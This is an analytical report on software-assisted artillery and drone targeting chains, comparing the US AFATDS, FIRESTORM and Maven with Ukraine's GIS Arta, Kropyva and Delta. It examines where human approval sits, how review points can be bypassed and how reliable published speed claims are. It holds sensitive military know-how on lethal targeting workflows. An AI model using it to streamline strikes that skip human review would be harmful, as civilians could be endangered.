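Automatic routing depends on a working digital connection. An observer can mark a target on a digital map and send it as a text message, which AFATDS routes through the intervention points and map checks to the guns. For ideal conditions, planners allowed ten seconds at each of the five posts between a platoon's observer and the howitzer, and 45 seconds for the crew to fire, or about a minute and a half in total.

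Between 2018 and 2020, trainers at the Army's National Training Center found that visiting units had trouble keeping these connections working and quickly went back to voice radio, especially when the fighting was intense and time was short. Automatic routing should have helped them most in those conditions.

The trainers blamed a lack of practice and poor maintenance. The Army could report an observer's armoured vehicle as fully working even if its digital fire support equipment was broken. New observers learned to use a map, compass and radio as a backup, and units that switched to them too early never became confident with the digital equipment. The trainers recommended weekly practice, starting with vehicles parked together and ending six weeks later with every unit in the field.

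Going back to voice because of a faulty radio also affects who reviews a mission, and can make a commander's settings much less effective. AFATDS cannot rank or check a spoken request until someone types it in. If that happens at the artillery battalion, the request may have bypassed the computers at the infantry battalion and the brigade, so their intervention points cannot stop it. Officers there can object only if they are listening on the radio.

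Sending requests by voice puts people back into the mission, since somebody has to listen and write them down, but that person may be a radio operator with no authority to judge the target. It can also bring back the problem Brant described in the 1980s, when whoever had the strongest radio signal sometimes got their request in first.

### FIRESTORM and Maven

The Army's newer projects use software earlier, to help identify the target. At Project Convergence, an exercise in the Arizona desert in 2020, the Army tested a program called FIRESTORM. It took in data from satellites, drones and ground sensors, ranked the targets and calculated which unit should attack each one. According to Breaking Defense's *A Slew To A Kill* (2020), FIRESTORM could then pass the target to AFATDS or turn a vehicle's gun towards it.

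Brigadier General Ross Coffman described FIRESTORM as "a computer brain that recommends the best shooter" in C4ISRNET's *The Army just conducted a massive test of its battlefield artificial intelligence* (2020). The U.S. Army's *Army to build on results from first Project Convergence exercise* adds that FIRESTORM also tasked the units. A person still decided whether to fire. Coffman told Breaking Defense that someone had to confirm that a detected force was an enemy or a threat before any fire mission, and that a soldier had to pull the trigger of a vehicle's gun.

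One demonstration shows how much this single approval could cover. Stars and Stripes' *In Arizona desert, the Army prepares to fight much faster* reports that a satellite spotted an object, which the software identified as an enemy air defence weapon. FIRESTORM gave it priority and recommended a howitzer. A commander became involved only after that, and decided to strike. The whole process took less than a minute, about as long as the Patriot crew had in 2003 to decide whether to fire on the Tornado.

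The software proposed the target's identification, its priority and the weapon to use, and the commander then had to judge all three together. In the older process, an observer or analyst normally identified the target before AFATDS ranked it. The demonstration took place on a test range, so it is weak evidence of how well a commander would spot a mistaken identification in a town. Roque (2020) also reported several misfires that day.

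The Maven Smart System is much more widely used. It began with a Pentagon project to apply AI to military intelligence, and the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps developed it for targeting in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. The Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*, written in 2023 by one of the corps's targeting officers, describes a target's path through the system.

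Image-recognition software searches satellite pictures covering hundreds of kilometres and marks objects such as missile launchers, towed guns and radars. An artillery intelligence officer and imagery analysts check the detections against the high-payoff target list, the target selection standards and the attack guidance matrix, all approved by the commander. They can reject a detection, and developers use these rejections to improve the software. Targets that pass go to a shared list for prioritisation and from there to AFATDS or to aircraft. In January 2023, the corps sent targets from North Carolina to the AFATDS of an artillery brigade in Nevada, and the brigade used them in a live firing.

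Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, classifies Maven as a decision-support system. It helps soldiers choose targets and match munitions to them, then sends each strike request up the chain of command for a commander's approval. She lists this matching among the tasks that staffs had to do by hand without Maven.

Probasco found that a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven could match the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. She deliberately left out operational details and compared the cells on efficiency, so the comparison cannot show which one made fewer mistakes.

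Army leaders hoped to reach 1,000 decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If 20 people shared these equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. That might be enough to dismiss a rock that the software has mistaken for a radar, but it is less than the two minutes the 3rd Infantry Division's officers could need just to check a gun's position, before they asked anyone for clearance. The corps still allowed much longer for sensitive targets, whose review it completed within two hours in the January exercise.

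Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* reports that by 2023 Maven had generated AFATDS fire missions during real operations in the Middle East. In 2026, the Pentagon decided to make Maven a programme of record, according to CSET's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026).

### Replacing AFATDS

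AFATDS is a single large program that takes a long time to update, as the U.S. Army's *AFATDS Gets an Upgrade* explains. The Army plans to divide AFATDS's work between two newer programs. The Artillery Execution Suite (AXS) will handle fire missions and send orders to the guns and launchers. Higher headquarters will use the Joint Targeting Integrated Command and Control Suite to develop targets and coordinate fire.

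In May 2025, the two programs worked together for the first time, according to the U.S. Army's *Army's developing Artillery Execution Suite completes first end-to-end fires thread*. The targeting suite sent a mission through AFATDS to AXS, which passed it to a rocket launcher for a practice run without a rocket. A sergeant who tested AXS said it was much faster but kept a familiar look on important screens, including the one for guidance. Users evidently still enter a commander's priorities in advance.

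The 4th Infantry Division first fired a howitzer with AXS that September. Breaking Defense's *In NGC2 first, Army uses beta artillery data tool in howitzer strike* (2025) describes the process the Army wanted to speed up. One group at division headquarters vetted a target, another managed the airspace and chose the type of weapon, and a third picked the artillery unit. The target then went to the fire direction centre that controlled the gun. AXS was supposed to move the data faster and do some of the analysis, but its task in the test was narrow. AXS had no range of weapons to choose from, so the test could not show whether it would pair weapons and targets well.

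The unit also fired with AFATDS for comparison. During rehearsals, soldiers had spent more than two hours fixing a fault in how AFATDS counted days, while AXS was ready before the crew had finished digging in the howitzer. Faster setup is an advantage for troops who move often, but it is separate from the time people spent deciding about a target.

Software also accounts for only part of the delay. Tomlin writes in *The Future of Cannon Artillery* that crews of the Army's towed 155 mm howitzers take more than 25 minutes on average to set up, fire a mission and move a safe distance away. A capable enemy could fire back within three to five minutes. Saving 30 seconds at a headquarters may help hit a moving target, but it will not get such a crew away before the enemy can fire back.

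Tomlin, a colonel and the assistant commandant of the Army's artillery school, also warned in 2026 that AXS could make missions slower. Without new radios, its data might stop at the battalion's fire direction centre, where an operator would have to type the coordinates into a separate AFATDS computer. This would put a person back into the process who could mistype a digit but would have no added authority to question the target.

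The move from AFATDS to AXS has been gradual even in the division that switched first. U.S. Army's *From Vietnam to the future* reports that a Vietnam veteran fired a ceremonial last round in September 2025 to mark the division's move. A photograph by Brandon (2026) shows a sergeant in the same division entering firing data into AFATDS in February 2026.

AXS is part of a larger programme, Next Generation Command and Control, which the Army declared ready to expand in July 2026. The division's commander told Army Times that it was "functional but not optimized" (*Army's new battlefield command system ready to scale*). GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) found that the Army hoped to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal year 2032, but had no detailed schedule or estimate of the full cost. AFATDS may therefore remain in use for years.

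The Army has also planned to test a more automatic route. In Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. Army 4th Infantry Division tests next-generation command systems*, a fire control officer from the division said that an exercise in 2026 would let her team test an "autonomous sensor-to-shooter" chain using AXS. It is unclear from her description whether a person would still approve each target, since "autonomous" could refer only to how data moves between the computers.

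Since the 1990s, AFATDS has let staffs remove the points where a mission stops for human review, and Army officers have recommended doing so for some targets. No public account documents a real mission that AFATDS took from detection to a firing unit without such a stop. Such missions may have happened without a public record, because many operational records are secret and officers have little reason to write about a target that nobody paused to consider. In the best-described wartime case, the 3rd Infantry Division's counterfire in Iraq, officers could have used a faster automatic route but chose to check every detection themselves.

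## GIS Arta and Kropyva in Ukraine, 2014 to 2022

When the war began in 2014, Ukraine's artillery had no system like AFATDS. In the Donbas, the eastern region where most of the fighting took place, Russian forces coordinated drones, electronic warfare and gun batteries closely enough to shell a Ukrainian position within 15 minutes of finding it. Fontanellaz writes in *….and now something entirely different…* that Russian artillery caused 80 percent of Ukraine's losses between mid-2014 and early 2015. Ukraine's defence ministry was desperate enough to accept help from volunteers, who wrote much of the software that its gunners came to use.

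### Two programs from volunteers

Yaroslav Sherstyuk, an artillery officer who had taught himself to program, wrote ArtOS in his spare time. It was a ballistic calculator that used the range and the weather to do technical fire direction. According to New America's *How Ukraine’s “Uber for Artillery” is Leading the Software War Against Russia* (2023), he withdrew it from the Android app store when Russia invaded Crimea in 2014. The army then began distributing it officially, and GIS Arta grew out of it. *Danger Close*, a report by the security company CrowdStrike on an app Sherstyuk wrote for the D-30 howitzer, found no sign that this app had ever been in the store. Sherstyuk said the D-30 app had about 9,000 users and cut the time to fire the gun from minutes to seconds.

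In November 2017, President Petro Poroshenko said that more than 70 percent of Ukraine's artillery and missile forces used ArtOS, as its developers reported in *Petro Poroshenko, President of Ukraine* (2017). GIS Arta's history is less clear. Kobzan (2022), in *GIS for the Armed Forces of Ukraine*, writes that the forces had used it since 2014, but Sherstyuk was still offering ArtOS to foreign armies in 2018. The developers' descriptions of ArtOS therefore show how the creator of GIS Arta thought a fire mission should run, but they do not prove that GIS Arta works the same way.

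Army SOS, a charity that had been taking food to soldiers and civilians in the Donbas, began developing software in 2015. It asked soldiers what they needed and built Kropyva (Ukrainian for "nettle"), a map application for ordinary Android tablets. United24 Media's *Ukraine’s Secret Weapon, 'Kropyva' Software* reports nearly 200,000 installations and describes Army SOS as independent of government oversight.

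Writers sometimes confuse the two programs. Fontanellaz says the Russian hacking group Fancy Bear reportedly targeted Kropyva between 2014 and 2016, but CrowdStrike found the group's malicious code from those years in a copy of Sherstyuk's howitzer app. Writers also call both programs "Uber for artillery" and make similar claims about their speed, so a figure quoted for one may have originally described the other.

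### From a mark on the map to the guns

With Kropyva, an observer marks an enemy position on a tablet. The software sends the mark to nearby artillery and helps guns in several places fire at the target together.

In *Modern Information Technologies of Battle Management to Increase the Effectiveness of Applying Artillery* (2020), Adamchuk, Horielyshev and colleagues describe Kropyva running on the duty artillery officer's computer and on the tablets of planning officers and artillery commanders. They proposed connecting it to two other programs, Delta and Kombat. Delta would gather reports from drones, cameras and radio reconnaissance. An operator would analyse the reports and transfer them to Kombat, a battle map for units from battalion down to platoon, and targets would go from there into Kropyva. This would put a person between the sensors and the guns, although they also wrote that enemy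 coordinates could pass from Delta to Kombat automatically. According to Janes, the defence minister ordered Delta into use at every level of the forces in 2025.

In New America's account, GIS Arta takes in reports from drones, observers with phones, radars that track enemy shells, and satellite images. Artillery units connect to the network and mark themselves as available. When a user selects a target on a touchscreen, the software highlights the batteries in range. An algorithm matches units to targets based on the type of target, position, range and suitable munitions. It might match a mortar team with infantry in the open and a howitzer with a vehicle. Several guns in different places can fire at the same target.

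According to ArtOS's *Terminal BC*, the battery commander's tablet receives targets either from a higher headquarters or directly from the battlefield, and he uses it to send orders to the senior battery officer. That officer's tablet does the ballistic calculations and sends the results to the gun commanders. According to ArtOS's *Terminal GC*, their tablets pass the settings to a display beside the soldier who aims the gun. Through the direct link from the battlefield, which resembles an American quickfire net, a target could reach the battery commander without anyone at a higher headquarters having looked at it.

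### Who or what chooses the gun

Accounts of GIS Arta disagree about whether the software or a person pairs weapons with targets. Kobzan, a land administration specialist who was also serving in the forces, writes that the software selects which artillery or missile system to use. Marques (2022), in *How radars, reconnaissance and software are shaping the artillery war in Ukraine*, says it distributes requests to the nearest available weapons. The commentator Trent Telenko, in a thread reposted by Low (2022), says it assigns targets to the nearest gun, mortar, rocket launcher or drone. New America also uses the word "assign", but the screen it describes only highlights batteries, which would leave the choice to a person.

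Masliuk, Havalko and Dzhyhomon (2022), researchers at Ukraine's National Defence University, however, wrote in *Main Problems and Ways to Solve Them in Creating Automated Control Systems for Rocket Forces and Artillery* that the armed forces had no automated command system for artillery. They wrote that the software in use covered at most 12 to 15 percent of the basic functions that needed automating, and only for small units and individual weapons. They may have counted only official systems, or they may have been comparing the software with a much more complete system, covering everything from planning to damage assessment. Poroshenko's 70 percent referred to users, so it could be accurate even if the program did only a small part of the work.

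They proposed choosing the firing unit automatically. A headquarters would send the target's coordinates to every artillery unit. Each unit would calculate how effectively it could attack the target and send back a score, along with whether it was able to fire, how soon, and how far its guns would have to turn. The headquarters would then give the mission to the most suitable units. None of the messages would contain a gun's position, so an intercepted message would be less useful to Russian gunners.

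The evidence suggests that GIS Arta and Kropyva showed or proposed suitable guns and that an artillery officer gave the order. Artillery officers held the Kropyva tablets, and in ArtOS orders passed through the battery commander. Kobzan's statement that the software selects the weapon is weaker evidence than it looks, because his sources on GIS Arta were its website, an arms manufacturers' association, a news article and a 2015 interview with Sherstyuk. None of these accounts names the commander who approves a GIS Arta mission. It was most likely the battery commander in an ArtOS battery, and the duty artillery officer or a commander above him in a unit with Kropyva.

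GIS Arta's algorithm remains unpublished. The US Army has published how AFATDS weights its four factors, but public descriptions of GIS Arta list only its inputs. It is unclear how much weight the software gives range relative to target type, and whether it compares all the waiting targets at once or takes them one at a time. It is also unclear whether a commander can enter guidance settings, such as a high-payoff target list, and whether the software accounts for how many shells a gun has left.

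### How far the comparison with Uber holds

The nickname fits the start of the process fairly well. Gun crews, like drivers, log on and mark themselves as free, and the software looks for a crew well placed for the job.

Unlike an Uber passenger, who orders a car for himself, an observer orders fire on somebody else and may be wrong about who it is. A gun crew is also under orders, whereas a driver can turn down a trip. An officer decides whether to fire at all, and Uber has no equivalent role.

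Distance is also a much poorer guide to choosing a gun than to choosing a car. Suppose a supply truck is six kilometres from a howitzer and seven from a heavy mortar that can just reach it. A rule that picks the nearest weapon assigns the howitzer to the truck. A minute later, an observer reports a rocket launcher 15 kilometres away, which only the howitzer can reach, but the howitzer is busy. An officer expecting launchers would have used the mortar on the truck. Staff using AFATDS could have set that preference in advance, and GIS Arta's algorithm may handle such cases too, but the word "nearest" suggests a simpler rule.

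### What the clocks measured

The best-known claim about GIS Arta is that it cut a 20-minute process to about a minute. Euromaidan Press' *NATO calls new software developed by Ukrainian Army an “Artillery Uber”* reports a similar claim from NATO's assistant secretary-general for emerging security challenges. He said Ukrainian soldiers could prepare a German-made PzH 2000 howitzer to fire in 50 seconds, while German and Dutch forces needed 20 minutes.

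Other figures measure different parts of the work. *ArtOS* (Sherstyuk, 2018) gives about two seconds for sending a finished command. According to EDR Magazine's *VNII Signal unveils the operational Planshet-A system*, Russia's arms exporter advertises 30 to 50 seconds for the Planshet-A, which it defines as the control cycle while a battery or battalion prepares its fire.

| Source | System | What the clock covers | Before | After |
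|---|---|---|---|---|
| New America | GIS Arta | From acquiring the target to the fire mission | Not given | 30 to 45 seconds |
| Marques | GIS Arta | Response to a request for fire | 20 minutes | Under a minute |
| Kobzan | GIS Arta | Preparing to fire | 20 minutes | 30 to 45 seconds |
| Euromaidan Press | "Artillery Uber" | Preparing a PzH 2000 to fire | 20 minutes (German and Dutch forces) | 50 seconds |
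| Fontanellaz | Kropyva | Engaging an unplanned target | 3 minutes (implied) | 1 minute |
| Fontanellaz | Kropyva | Opening fire on enemy artillery | 5 minutes (implied) | 30 seconds |
| Sherstyuk | ArtOS | Sending a finished command | Not given | About 2 seconds |
| EDR Magazine | Planshet-A (Russian) | Control cycle while preparing fire | Not given | 30 to 50 seconds |

The "before" times for Kropyva follow from Fontanellaz's statement that it made these tasks three and ten times faster. They are hard to reconcile with the 20-minute figure. If Ukrainian gunners without Kropyva could already engage an unplanned target in three minutes, the 20 minutes must cover much more than that task. *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting* (Zabrodskyi et al., 2022) reports the same improvements as percentages, and its numbers match Fontanellaz's so exactly that both probably come from one source.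 Kobzan cites the 2015 interview with Sherstyuk for his 30 to 45 seconds, so that figure isn't a new measurement and predates the full-scale invasion by more than six years.

The shorter times generally can't include the shells' flight to the target. RUSI's *Russia's Artillery War in Ukraine* gives the flight time of a 155 mm shell over 25 kilometres as 75 seconds, and the physical limit for a whole engagement as close to three minutes. A claim of under a minute must therefore cover only the time to the order or the first shot, unless the target is much closer.

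The PzH 2000 comparison is also flawed because the howitzer has its own fire control computer and can aim itself, so a German crew does not need 20 minutes to point it. The longer figure probably includes steps that the shorter one leaves out, such as waiting for a headquarters to clear the mission. Telenko, who counts from the request for fire to the moment the crew fires, blamed American delays on checks to avoid friendly fire and on legal reviews. If he was right, some of Ukraine's advantage came from doing fewer checks, or from doing them beforehand, and other armies would not gain that part by adopting better software. But careful checking need not take 20 minutes. In Iraq, the 3rd Infantry Division checked every radar detection and still fired, on average, in about a third of that time.

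### What held the guns back

For much of 2022, Ukraine's artillery was short of guns and ammunition, which software could not supply. Zabrodskyi and colleagues report that Ukraine began the full-scale war with 1,176 guns and howitzers against Russia's 2,433, and with enough ammunition for just over six weeks of intense fighting. Explosions at Ukrainian arsenals between 2014 and 2018, which they attribute to Russian sabotage, had destroyed more than 210,000 tonnes of ammunition, three times what the army used in five years of war in the Donbas.

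A battery that receives 60 shells a day and needs 20 for each target can attack three targets a day, whether it prepares each mission in 20 minutes or one. Faster preparation still helps, because the battery can hit a target before it moves and waste fewer shells. But Adamchuk and colleagues expected their combined system to pass information and attack targets five to six times faster while saving only 10 percent of the ammunition, or six of the 60 shells in this example.

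Safety also limited how long a unit could fire from one position. Masliuk and colleagues pointed out that the official ammunition norms for some targets required 15 minutes or more of firing, while a unit should stay in one position for no more than five. Even with no preparation time, such a unit would have to leave after firing about a third of its shells. They recommended using more guns against each target. Markov, of Bulgaria's Rakovski National Defence College, found that in practice armies now usually attack a target with only one gun, or at most two. Drones made this more practical, because an operator who sees where the first shell lands can correct the next.

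The software also depended on a working connection. Russian hackers attacked Ukraine's satellite terminals at the start of the invasion, and the Starlink satellite network replaced them. Kobzan ranks Starlink beside GIS Arta as one of two components of victory. Rubel and Hrytsiuk (2025) write in *Current State of Automated Fire Control Systems for Artillery Systems* that Ukrainian systems perform well only with a stable link and enough skilled operators. No published figures show how long Ukrainian officers took to give approval, so its share of the delay is unknown. Ammunition is the best-documented limit for the spring and summer of 2022.

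### The river crossing of May 2022

In May 2022, Russian troops tried to cross the Siverskyi Donets river on pontoon bridges near the village of Bilohorivka. Ukrainian artillery and aircraft wrecked the bridges and destroyed dozens of armoured vehicles on both banks. The Times of London gave GIS Arta part of the credit, and its report did much to make the software famous abroad. *Říká se mu „dělostřelecký Uber“*, techsvet.cz's Czech summary of that report, says the software identifies a target and then picks suitable weapons within range.

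A Ukrainian military engineer who posted online as Maxim described the battle differently. He had scouted the river beforehand, worked out where the Russians could build a bridge, and advised the troops there to listen for motorboats. By his account, heavy artillery opened fire about 20 minutes after a reconnaissance unit confirmed that the Russians were building one, and aircraft joined later.

That interval is the same as the slow time that GIS Arta supposedly replaced. The delay may have been deliberate, since a commander might wait for more vehicles to gather. Still, speed mattered less against a half-built bridge, which could not move, and the gunners had good reason to expect one at that spot. Choosing between guns is also much easier than usual when most of those in range are going to fire at the same place. GIS Arta could have helped instead by giving scattered guns the same coordinates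 and coordinating their fire. Nobody has published the mission records that would show whether it did, so its part in the victory is plausible but unproven.

### Single guns and junior officers

In 112.ua's *The Defense Forces have changed the tactics of artillery use*, Colonel Serhiy Musiyenko, deputy commander of Ukraine's rocket forces and artillery, explained how the guns had spread out. A battery's four to six guns used to stand in a line about 50 metres apart, all controlled by the senior battery officer. Russian forces would now find and destroy such a line, so each gun works alone, with its own communications, and coordinates with others at a distance. Musiyenko said Russian artillery took longer to spread out because it lacked the means to communicate.

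Bondar (2025), in *How Ukraine's War is Reshaping C4ISR for the Modern Battlefield*, writes that Ukrainian leaders also gave small units and junior officers wide freedom to decide, because central orders could not keep up with Russian advances along a front of more than 1,000 kilometres. Commanders chose to do this, and the software made it easier. The Russian army took similar shortcuts under the same pressure. RUSI describes an article in a Russian military journal about an officer who bypassed the artillery commander and sent his requests straight to the batteries.

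Brant had recommended moving control forward, but an officer near the fighting knows less about the other targets that need the same shells. Ukrainian developers have since built tools that give headquarters a better overview. The 7th Rapid Response Corps' *“Prometheus” brings firepower* (2026) describes a system that lets artillery commanders monitor how much ammunition their units use. Staff using KRIP-A, another new system, plan fire at a command post and send the tasks to the guns, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine develops automated artillery fire control system KRIP-A* (2026).

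Friendly troops still had some protection. Kombat shows the positions of neighbouring units on its map, and Adamchuk and colleagues list preventing friendly fire among its main benefits. As with AFATDS, this works only if the positions are current. People also still had to coordinate, and the 43rd Separate Artillery Brigade's job advertisement *Duty Officer, Artillery Reconnaissance Command Post* lists arranging reconnaissance, further reconnaissance and attacks with neighbouring units among the officer's duties. The brigade uses the PzH 2000, and a 50-second time measured at the howitzer would not include the time this coordination takes.

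Much less is public about the protection of civilians. Marques notes that rules of engagement still affect how quickly guns can respond, but doesn't describe how officers apply them. The published descriptions of GIS Arta and Kropyva mention no equivalent of the no-fire areas that make AFATDS stop a mission. Ukrainian staffs may mark such places or keep lists of them elsewhere. Drones give observers a better view than binoculars did, and Isegoria's *No Western artillery system is as capable* quotes a claim that users can verify targets visually almost at once. However, a drone camera that identifies a tank can't show whether civilians are sheltering in a cellar beside it.

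The job of checking for civilians therefore seems to fall mainly to the person watching the video and the officer who gives the order. According to United24 Media, Kropyva shows each user only the information relevant to his role, which limits what the Russians can learn from a captured tablet. It could also mean that a gun crew receives coordinates but no picture of what is there, and so can add little to the check.

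## Delta and the shared target map, 2022 to 2026

Delta can attach a photograph or video, the time of the sighting and the name of the crew that reported it to an enemy gun's coordinates on the map. Anyone with permission can view this information. Ukrainian forces use the shared map to pass targets to drone crews as well as to artillery.

The volunteer group Aerorozvidka, which flew reconnaissance drones in the Donbas from 2014, created Delta because the group's sightings were reaching artillery crews too slowly. In *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon*, a New York Times article by Méheut and Konovalova (2026), Yaroslav Honchar, one of the group's founders, says that each sighting went through a chain of radio calls and the target had often gone by the time anyone could fire. Accounts of when work on Delta began range from 2015 to 2017. NATO helped pay for it, but for years most of the Ukrainian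 army preferred paper maps and radios.

After Russia invaded in February 2022, Honchar used Delta in nearly encircled Kyiv to combine intelligence reports with tips from civilians who saw tanks passing their houses, and Ukrainian troops attacked the weak points he found. That summer, headquarters sent Delta to the southern front, although it had "barely been tested in battle" (The Japan Times, 2022). *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026) reports that some brigades adopted Delta much faster than others, and that soldiers often moved information between programs by sending screenshots.

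The defence ministry took over Delta in 2023. In August 2025 the minister, Denys Shmyhal, ordered its use at every level of command, according to the ministry's *The DELTA combat system has been deployed across all levels*. He gave no timetable. Rozouvan, in *Ukraine's Delta system to become ‘only source for data transfers' across AFU*, thought it unclear whether Delta would become the main command system, since many units also used Kropyva. Two months later the ministry reported that the number of units using Delta had risen by nearly 10 percent, so some had evidently not used it before the order.

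### The map and the programs around it

The map, now called Monitor, is the oldest part of Delta. Users add enemy positions to it and filter them by type, area or time. According to *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, Delta never deletes this information, so users can follow one object for months. An officer showed Méheut and Konovalova a red diamond that marked a Russian howitzer. Beside it was a record of when someone first saw the gun, which Ukrainian units had attacked it, and how often. The next crew can therefore avoid attacking a wreck or repeating a method that failed.

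Vezha (Ukrainian for "tower") collects live video from drones. A territorial defence battalion wrote it, and the ministry added it to Delta in 2024. Staff watch video from several drones at once, talk to the crews, and mark what they see on the map. By mid-2026 Delta carried more than 75,000 video streams a day.

Mission Control began as a timetable for drone flights. Crews entered the time, place and purpose of each flight so that they would not jam one another or compete for the same radio frequency. Since early 2026 they have also had to record the results there. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Two months since the launch of Mission Control within the DELTA ecosystem*, this replaced two written reports, which could take a busy unit several hours to complete.

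Target Hub is the part of Delta closest to weapon-target pairing. Staff use it to create targets, set their priority, assign them to units and share them with neighbours, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *DELTA has introduced a module that facilitates the coordination of fire missions*. It also shows which targets a unit is already dealing with.

### Avengers finds objects

Avengers is an image-recognition program that searches the video for military equipment. It helps identify the object, which is the first decision in a fire mission, but does not help choose who attacks it.

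*Order on implementing DELTA provides Defence Forces with a legal framework*, published by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence in October 2025, reports that Avengers has an accuracy of about 70 percent and an average detection time of 2.2 seconds. Detection at night was still in development. In an August 2026 article for the Modern War Institute, James Andreasen, a US Army helicopter instructor who had spent six months with the American military group that assists Ukraine, explained the 70 percent as the share of visible enemy equipment that Avengers finds, which would mean it misses about 30 of every 100 visible vehicles. The ministry's wording could also mean that about 30 of every 100 identifications are wrong.

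A missed vehicle is a lost opportunity, but a false alert could put a farmer's tractor on the target map unless the reviewer notices. The ministry said that updates had greatly reduced false detections, but did not say how many remained.

Some drones also use image recognition to stay on a target during the last seconds of flight, after a person has chosen it. Andreasen reports that experienced pilots often prefer to steer by hand because they hit more often that way. He says systems that search for, select and attack targets on their own are still uncommon.

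### One vehicle and one running man

Andreasen describes how a target moves through Delta. An operator has 30 video feeds on a Vezha screen, and Avengers flags a probable vehicle in another crew's video. Someone reviews the video and classifies the object only as far as the picture allows, perhaps as "howitzer" or just as "car" or "unknown", then publishes it to the map, where every authorised user in the area can see it.

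Several people can now work at once. The reconnaissance crew keeps watching, an analyst checks the identification, and a strike crew works out whether it has the range, warhead and time to attack. The vehicle is inside the unit's own area and the local commander has delegated authority, so he can attack without asking a higher headquarters.

The 3rd Infantry Division's officers in Iraq also saved time by doing several jobs in parallel, but a senior officer waited for all the clearances before ordering the rockets to fire. Andreasen does not explain which checks a Ukrainian commander must wait for. If the analyst needs four minutes and the strike crew is ready in two, someone has to decide whether striking the vehicle is worth the risk of a mistake. Andreasen apparently built the scene from separate observations, and he does not report how often reviewers reject an alert.

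Méheut and Konovalova watched an attack from an underground command post of the First Separate Assault Regiment. On the drone video, software had drawn green frames around Russian equipment, blue frames around Ukrainian forces, and orange frames where it was hard to tell them apart. A red frame then appeared around a Russian soldier running along a tree line. A duty officer typed the soldier's coordinates into a computer, and Delta automatically marked the position on the map for all nearby units. Within minutes three attack drones were in the air. The first missed. The officer then shared the position and the footage with drone crews in two other units, who could try next.

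In this case the officer passed the target on, whereas in Andreasen's account other crews can find it on the map themselves. The reporters do not say who ordered the launch or chose the drones. They also do not describe anyone checking the identification after the frame turned red, although the troops were watching the same video and may have needed only a glance to confirm it.

Targets can now also be as small as a single soldier. A staff using AFATDS would have been unlikely to fire a missile at one soldier, and could set a minimum mission value to prevent it. Cheap drones remove much of the reason for such limits, but they leave people with far more targets to judge.

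### Who picks the shooter

The more detailed accounts of Delta describe people choosing which unit strikes a target. Militarnyi's *DELTA System Scalable to All Levels of Command* says that users of Target Hub assign targets to units. According to Euromaidan Press' *8th Corps pioneers “Uber” for strikes* (2026), Delta shows which units are available to hit a target, and a command then goes to one of them. The corps described its own staff as assigning "the nearest available 'car'". Méheut and Konovalova make the choice sound automatic when they write that Delta "distributes the targets" to thousands of drones.

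In a separate Ukrainian app, a single operator also assigns targets to drone crews from a tablet, Mukhina (2026) reports in *Ukraine’s new Hryfon Zakhid runs the whole drone chain on one screen*.

Delta seems to narrow the choice of units and leave the pairing to a person. AFATDS was more automatic in the 1990s, because it chose a weapon and could send the mission on without review. No public account describes Delta doing this.

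The ministry has not published how Target Hub determines which units are available. It is also unclear whether the software ranks the units, and if so, whether by distance, type of warhead or something else. The ranking could matter a great deal, because if a busy officer always takes the first unit on the list, the software is in effect choosing which unit fires.

Target Hub's display of targets that crews are already handling has a clearer benefit. Suppose two drone crews each have a 50 percent chance of destroying a truck, and there are two equally valuable trucks. If both crews attack the same truck, they destroy 0.75 trucks on average. If they attack different trucks, the average is 1. Crews who cannot see each other's plans may easily choose the same truck. With the display, a commander can still deliberately send several drones at one target, as in the attack on the running soldier.

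### The right to order an attack

Andreasen writes that Ukrainian commanders delegate engagement authority to the lowest level able to act. A commander responsible for an area can attack a valid target there with any available weapon. Reports no longer have to pass through higher headquarters, which still set priorities, boundaries and restrictions and can intervene because they see the same map.

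Not every unit worked this way. The 8th Corps said that before it used Target Hub, a unit had to write a report on each target, send it up the chain of command and wait for a decision, sometimes for three days. Military insiders told Euromaidan Press that the forces could be top-heavy and that junior officers feared punishment for going against a superior. In September 2026, Donald Hill's review for iPress described General Mykhailo Drapatyi's plans to delegate more and centralise less, which suggests that some commanders were still not delegating.

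The 8th Corps tested its new procedure during two months of fighting in the north-east and announced that attacks now took minutes. Two changes could explain this, one in software and one in command. Units can send a target through Delta faster than they could write and forward a report. They also no longer wait for a higher headquarters to decide, which is much like switching off an intervention point in AFATDS. The corps did not say who now approves an attack. It blamed the old delay on paperwork, but a headquarters may also have used some of that time to check what the target was or who lived nearby.

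Kostiuk and colleagues conclude that people in Ukraine keep control of lethal decisions, but that leaves open how much a person checks. Andreasen mentions restrictions on fire, but neither he nor the ministry describes Delta stopping a mission because the target is in a no-fire area.

### What the ministry counts

Almost all figures for Delta's results come from the Ukrainian defence ministry, which has an interest in the system's success and has changed what it reports over time. Scroll.media's *DELTA Officially Adopted by All Defense Forces* specifies that the yearly total announced in August 2025 covered only hits by strike drones. The newest count of confirmed hits comes from the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit*, and RBC-Ukraine's *Зростання в 9 разів* reports the ministry's count of missions.

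| Period | Figure | What it counts | Daily average |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | More than 2,000 a day | Targets that Delta helped forces to attack | More than 2,000 |
| Year to August 2025 | More than 500,000 | Verified targets destroyed or damaged by strike drones | About 1,400 |
| August to October 2025 | More than 130,000 | Verified targets destroyed or damaged, a quarter of them people | About 2,100 |
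| June 2026 | 200,218 | Confirmed drone strikes on people, vehicles, weapons and shelters, and Russian drones shot down | About 6,700 |
| To 1 October 2026 | More than 3 million | Strike missions recorded in Mission Control | Not given |

The daily average of confirmed hits roughly tripled between the autumn of 2025 and June 2026. Ukraine was using many more drones, so a large increase is plausible. But the June figure includes shelters and Russian drones, and the ministry did not say whether the earlier figures did. The count is also used in a programme that rewards units for confirmed hits, which gives crews a good reason to record them.

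In its June announcement, the ministry said that Delta had collected 820,000 reports on the results of attacks over the past year. But it also said that monthly confirmed hits had risen steadily from 105,798 in January to 200,218 in June, which would total about 900,000 in those six months alone. One report may cover several hits, or the two numbers may come from different parts of the system.

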